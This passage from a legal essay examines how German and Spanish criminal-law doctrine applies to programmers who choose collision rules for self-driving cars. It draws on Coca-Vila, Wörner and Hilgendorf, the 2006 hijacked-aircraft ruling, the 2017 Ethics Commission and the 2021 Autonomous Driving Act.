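The lottery applies when a careless pedestrian suddenly crosses in front of the car. If the car brakes, a motorcyclist following too closely will crash into its rear window and die, and if it does not brake, it will kill the pedestrian. Coca-Vila considers the pedestrian and the motorcyclist equally responsible and both default bearers, so either course is lawful and the car decides at random.

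The German lawyer Harro Otto devised this case in the early 1970s, with a human at the wheel, to challenge the view of most German lawyers that a duty not to act takes priority over a conflicting duty to act when the interests on both sides are equal. This rule explains why a surgeon may not take a kidney from someone in the waiting room to save the patient on the operating table. In Otto's case, however, the rule would require the driver to run over the pedestrian, because braking is an act that kills the motorcyclist.

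Defenders of the ranking have tried to avoid this result by rewording the duties. Some restate the ban on killing the motorcyclist as a duty to maintain speed, and others restate the duty to brake as a prohibition. Coca-Vila objects that this evades the real question of why a person may sometimes save one life by an act that ends another. The wording of a duty is a poor basis for deciding who dies if lawyers can phrase any duty as either a command or a prohibition.

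Coca Vila also points out in *La colisión entre razones de obligación* that Article 11 of the Spanish Criminal Code treats certain omissions as fully equivalent to acts. Defenders of the ranking have not explained how the two can be equivalent if one always gives way to the other. He does not accept the high threshold for aggressive necessity as evidence for the ranking either. A lifeguard with a duty to help a bather also needs a substantially weightier interest to justify breaking that duty for reasons of solidarity, even though the breach is an omission. He concludes that the threshold protects autonomy whether the duty is broken by an act or an omission. The surgeon still may not take the kidney, because the patient who needs it is the default bearer and the person in the waiting room is uninvolved.

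Cuello Contreras (2022) reviewed Coca-Vila's 2016 book for the Spanish law journal *InDret* in *Los límites de la normativización del Derecho penal en situaciones de necesidad* and defended the ranking as a criterion. He thinks autonomy and solidarity provide a better system than the older ad hoc criteria, but that the system still needs the ranking at decisive points. In his view, nobody can have a duty to kill to save a life, however much they owe the person in danger. He notes that Coca-Vila himself would not require a father to kill a stranger to save his child. Cuello Contreras takes this to show that the law demands far more when it orders people to act than when it orders them to refrain.

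The father's case does not settle the dispute, because Coca-Vila can explain it without the ranking, since the child is the default bearer and the stranger is uninvolved. Coca-Vila and Cuello Contreras agree that the driver in Otto's case may do either. Cuello Contreras thinks the traditional approach handles this case equally well, since the driver needs some room to manoeuvre and is not acting in order to kill anyone. But a surgeon who takes a kidney to save a patient is not acting in order to kill anyone either. A defender of the ranking therefore needs another reason to treat the driver differently from the surgeon, and the idea of a default bearer provides one.

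A more important disagreement for programmers is whether a justified outcome is required or only permitted. For Coca-Vila, the law requires one particular outcome unless the claims are equal. Cuello Contreras thinks justifications involve weighing and often leave more than one lawful option. He agrees that a rescuer should put an innocent person before the one who caused the danger, but he does not think this obliges anyone to sacrifice the person at fault by a positive act. His examples are about doctors and rescuers, but applied to the ten young people in the road, his argument casts doubt on any duty to steer the car back towards them.

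Pantaleón Díaz (2022), in *Justificación penal, sacrificio y unas abejas*, argues that a theory of justification only has to explain why a person may act and need not show that the victim has a duty to tolerate the harm. Coca-Vila instead starts from what he can justify to the person who will die. If Pantaleón Díaz is right, a programmer could lawfully send the car into the braking lane without anyone having to show that the children must accept their deaths.

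## Criminal liability and the dispute since 2017

Coca-Vila sets a "standard of behaviour" for a car that cannot avoid hurting someone. He leaves it to others to decide whether programmers or users should be punished if the car behaves differently. He assumes only that some person is responsible for the rule the car follows. This is usually the designer, but it can be the user if users can adjust the settings, for instance by filling in an ethical questionnaire.

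His theory nevertheless implies that a programmer who installs a rule the justifications support does nothing unlawful, even if someone dies when a car follows it. It also implies that a programmer who makes cars mount the pavement to save their occupants acts unlawfully and cannot plead the pressure of the moment. Coca-Vila comes close to saying this when he discusses the car that must either brake or run over a pedestrian. If the usual ranking of duties were right, he writes, whoever programmed the car to brake "would have committed unlawful homicide".

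In a footnote, Coca-Vila asks whether the law could excuse owners who alter the software so that the car always protects them, but does not answer. An owner changing the settings at home is not in the present danger that section 35 requires.

The theory leaves much about criminal liability unsettled. Suppose two programmers write the same unlawful pavement rule, but only one of their cars ever has to use it. Under the theory, both rules are equally wrong, but homicide requires a death. A court would also have to decide whether the programmer intended the death, whether the programmer's work caused it, and who in a large company counts as the programmer. These problems hardly arise in Coca-Vila's 2021 article on triage, which concerns doctors who make the choice and carry it out themselves.

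### Is the programmer a switchman?

German lawyers have argued about liability mainly by comparing the programmer with Welzel's railway official. Hilgendorf and Schuster reject the comparison. As Wörner summarises their argument, the official applies existing rules to people already in danger, whereas the programmer makes a rule for everyone to reduce the overall risk. Schuster argues in Hilgendorf's volume that such a rule is in everyone's interest. He therefore considers it conceivable that software which lowers each person's risk of dying does not create a danger of which the law disapproves, in which case a court could decline to attribute the death to the programmer.

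Hilgendorf's chapter is more cautious than the summary suggests. He thinks that killing an innocent person is always unlawful, however many others it saves, but that some wrongs are greater than others and the car should commit the smallest. In one of his examples, three children jump in front of a car. It will hit all three if it goes straight, two if it steers right and one if it steers left. It should steer left, although killing that child is still a wrong. But if three injured people are lying in the road and one person is standing beside the road, the car must not swerve, because only the people in the road were in danger.

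In a 2017 article that Wörner discusses, Thomas Weigend, another criminal lawyer, argues that the programmer has two conflicting duties of equal rank. The programmer may not make the car kill the person in front of it, and may not make it kill a passer-by either. Weigend therefore allows the programmer to fulfil either duty and to leave the choice to a random generator. Coca-Vila also accepts a random choice, but only when neither side has the better claim.

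Wörner argues that the duties do not conflict, because the programmer can obey both by not programming any killing. Saving the people in front of the car requires a positive command. If the car can avoid them only by hitting uninvolved people, a command to swerve amounts to a command to kill those people. In her view, the programmer has to apply the law as the railway official does, but does not have the official's excuse.

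The weak point in this argument is the idea of "not programming", because, as Schuster argued, an instruction not to steer is also an act. Hilgendorf likewise treats driving straight into someone as an act, and compares it to a marksman shooting his target, which is more than a failure to aim elsewhere. If he is right, Wörner needs another reason to protect the people beside the road. Hilgendorf's own reason is that they were in no danger until the car turned towards them.

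### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

Wörner also argues that only the legislature could allow programmers to sacrifice a few people to save many, and that it has already failed to create such a permission in a similar case. A German law of January 2005 allowed the armed forces to shoot down aircraft that terrorists had hijacked to use as weapons. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this provision on 15 February 2006. It found it inconceivable, given the constitutional guarantee of human dignity, that a statute could authorise killing innocent people and so reduce them to objects of an operation to rescue others. Wörner concludes that programmers cannot have such a permission because parliament could not grant it.

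The ruling is a problem for arguments that rely on the victims being unknown, because the court rejected a rule that parliament had also written in advance, for passengers nobody could yet name. The cases differ in that a minister would have had to decide about a particular aircraft with particular people on board, whereas nobody makes such a decision when a car steers. Wörner also notes that the court ruled only on whether a statute may permit the killing and left open whether criminal law might justify or excuse the person who shoots.

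The ruling also creates a problem for Coca-Vila, who wants the legislature to decide how cars behave in a collision. A statute that required cars to enter the braking lane even when children were playing there would order the killing of innocent children to save a passenger. He could answer that the harm falls on the children by default, so nobody is sacrificing them. But the court protected passengers on a hijacked aircraft even though they are also already in grave danger.

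### Five youths, a mother and her child

To test her view, Wörner imagines five young people who suddenly run into the road. Because of oncoming traffic, the car can spare them only by steering right, where it would kill a mother and her child. She concludes that the programmer must not let the car steer right, so it will hit the five. She admits this result is hardly satisfying, but considers it lawful.

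Coca-Vila would reach the same result because the young people were careless, as in his case of the elderly cyclist. Wörner relies instead on the duty not to kill uninvolved people by an act. Hilgendorf's principle also protects the mother and child, since they were not in danger before. The three theories differ on the programmer's position but lead to the same instruction in this case.

Coca-Vila and Wörner reach different conclusions when the facts change. In Coca-Vila's example, the car has already swerved towards the cyclist, and he requires it to turn back. Wörner does not discuss this variation, but her principle seems to require the car to stay on course and kill the cyclist, because turning back would be a new act that kills people who are no longer in danger. Coca-Vila also requires the car to enter the braking lane, which Wörner's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people would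 forbid. If she is right, a programmer who followed Coca-Vila's advice would have arranged an unlawful killing.

That programmer might still have an excuse that does not depend on the pressure of an emergency. Under section 17 of the German Criminal Code, a person acts without guilt if they did not realise the act was unlawful and could not have avoided the mistake. The courts apply this strictly, but a programmer who had taken careful legal advice on a question on which specialists disagree would have a serious argument that the mistake was unavoidable.

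### Intent without a known victim

The charge would depend on whether the programmer intended the death. In German law, foreseeing a possible death and accepting it can be enough for intent. Schuster, writing in Hilgendorf's volume, thinks it would be hard to deny that a developer foresees and accepts a death, because the developer writes the instruction precisely for the case in which someone will be hit. He therefore considers a prosecution for intentional homicide possible.

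Hilgendorf disagrees. He does not think makers intend fatal accidents, because they know only that such accidents are statistically almost certain, not when or where they will happen or who will die. This is convincing for the general decision to sell cars, but less so for an instruction that determines which person a car will hit. Someone who leaves a bomb in a busy square does not know who will die either, yet clearly intends to kill. The car maker differs from the bomber in that its product has a benefit, which is a reason to accept the risk, not evidence that the maker lacked intent.

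### Permitted risk

Lawyers discuss such benefits under the heading of permitted risk. The law accepts some dangerous activities because they are useful, and does not hold people responsible for the resulting harm if they took proper care. Hilgendorf quotes the criminal lawyer Karl Binding, who wrote in 1919 that the more indispensable an action is, the greater the risk a person may take in performing it. Airbags and seat belts occasionally kill people, but their makers are not negligent if the products are as safe as current technology allows.

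Hilgendorf applies this to software that chooses between collisions. The maker must do everything possible and reasonable to limit the harm, and must monitor and improve the system after selling it. A maker who does so is not negligent, but the killing itself remains unlawful, so the person in the car's path may dodge or resist. Coca-Vila, by contrast, considers a collision rule lawful only if the law can also justify the resulting harm to the victim.

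Armin Engländer objected that permitted risk covers only harm that a person has no power to prevent, whereas a different program could prevent a programmed death. Hilgendorf answers that this power belongs to the manufacturer, not to the user who starts the car. That defends the user well but does not help the manufacturer. Hilgendorf also points out that Engländer goes on to accept permitted risk for manufacturers under certain conditions.

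Wörner gives permitted risk a much smaller role. If the programmer knowingly makes the car swerve into the mother and child, she does not accept that the general benefits of self-driving cars make the killing lawful. An instruction to stay on course is lawful without appeal to permitted risk. Permitted risk becomes relevant when the programmer has written the correct rules but the car misreads the scene, either detecting a dilemma where there is none or overlooking a way out. If the programmer could not have prevented the error, a court may decline to attribute the harm to the programmer, because society would otherwise have to give up the safety gains of these cars.

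An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a car's software can misclassify a collision. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, as it was programmed to do, and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible rule after many collisions, but not when a person is under the car.

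US federal prosecutors brought a criminal case against Cruise over a report to the authorities that had left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The case therefore did not test whether a developer is criminally liable for what its software does on the road.

### Foreseeability and negligence

If a programmer did not intend the harm, a prosecutor can still try to prove negligence. One requirement is that the programmer could have foreseen it.

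Susanne Beck, in Hilgendorf's volume, explains why the foreseeability test works badly for self-driving cars. If liability required the programmer to foresee the particular accident and the car's response, it would hardly ever arise, since nobody can predict these in detail. If it required only foreseeing that some car would someday injure someone, the test would always be met, and makers would have to stop producing the cars. Beck therefore wants the likelihood and severity of the harm to help determine how much care the maker must take, rather than letting foreseeability decide liability.

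The required care is hard to define for a new technology. Brian Valerius, in another chapter of Hilgendorf's volume, starts from manufacturers' existing duties to avoid faults in design and production, give adequate instructions, watch how the product performs and recall it if necessary. Courts can look at technical standards, but complying with them does not prove that a manufacturer was careful, because science may have advanced since they were published.

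Causation is also difficult to establish, because the car processes information and selects a manoeuvre long after the programmer has finished. Beck does not think this alone breaks the link between the programmer and the harm. Programmers also cannot avoid responsibility by leaving dilemmas unregulated, since they can foresee them and could have decided how to handle them. But a pedestrian's misconduct may break the link. The five youths' carelessness could therefore help a programmer accused of negligence, even under Wörner's theory, in which it has no bearing on where the car should go.

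Coca-Vila usually speaks of a single designer, but in a company lawyers may choose a rule, engineers write it and managers approve it. Beck's list of possible defendants also includes researchers, sellers, owners and drivers. People who divide a task may normally rely on one another to be careful. Beck thinks this principle is harder to apply when they pass part of the task to a machine, because a machine cannot be held responsible for its mistakes.

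German criminal law does not punish companies themselves, so a prosecutor has to find individuals who are responsible. In 1990, the Federal Court of Justice held a company's managing directors responsible for failing to recall a leather spray that had made users ill. It did not accept the defence that a director who voted for a recall would have been outvoted by the others. Valerius cites the decision as evidence that the duties in civil product liability may also be the basis for criminal liability. The decision would help a prosecutor if managers kept a faulty program in use after learning of the fault, but it does not settle whether a programmed rule that works as planned is lawful.

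### From the Ethics Commission to legislation

In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. It noted that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame. Courts make such judgments after the event, taking special circumstances into account, and the commission did not think these judgments could readily become general rules set in advance. It concluded that programmers cannot standardise genuine choices between lives in a way that is beyond ethical doubt.

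Coca-Vila starts from the same difference between driver and programmer but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the law must provide clear rules. Even if the commission is right, the car will do something, so some instruction has to determine what it does. The commission itself prohibited distinctions based on personal features such as age or sex, as well as offsetting victims against one another. It also said that those who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people. But it thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, which leaves some room for Schuster's argument.

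Kirchmair writes that the commission's report helped lead to Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, but describes the Act's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". The Act requires a system that avoids and reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The car must therefore hit a parked car rather than a person, and it may not favor the young over the old. The Act leaves open whether a car may spare the larger group or must protect people who were not already in danger.

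The Act also does not mention fault. Coca-Vila's rule about the reckless young adults seems compatible with the Act, because running carelessly into the road is conduct, not a personal characteristic in the ordinary sense. His rule about the motorcyclist without a helmet is less clearly compatible, because a court would have to decide whether protective clothing is a personal characteristic.

EU rules from 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles contain the same ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. They also forbid a car from prioritising its occupants' lives over those of people outside it, which rules out Belay's proposal. Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, ask whether EU lawmakers are neglecting criminal liability by concentrating on technical standards.

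Norbert Paulo and Kirchmair want the public to settle the remaining questions. In a passage Hölzer quotes in *Enter Technico*, they write that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". Coca-Vila would object that a majority has no authority over the rights of the person who dies. In Germany, the 2006 ruling also limits what a majority can enact.

Official approval gives manufacturers some protection. Schuster thinks that selling and operating an approved vehicle fall within the permitted risk, even though accidents will happen. But he treats the instruction for a dilemma as a separate problem, because whoever writes it has accepted that a particular manoeuvre may kill. Where the Act does not cover that manoeuvre, a German court would have to apply the general homicide offences and the same law of necessity that it applies to a human driver.
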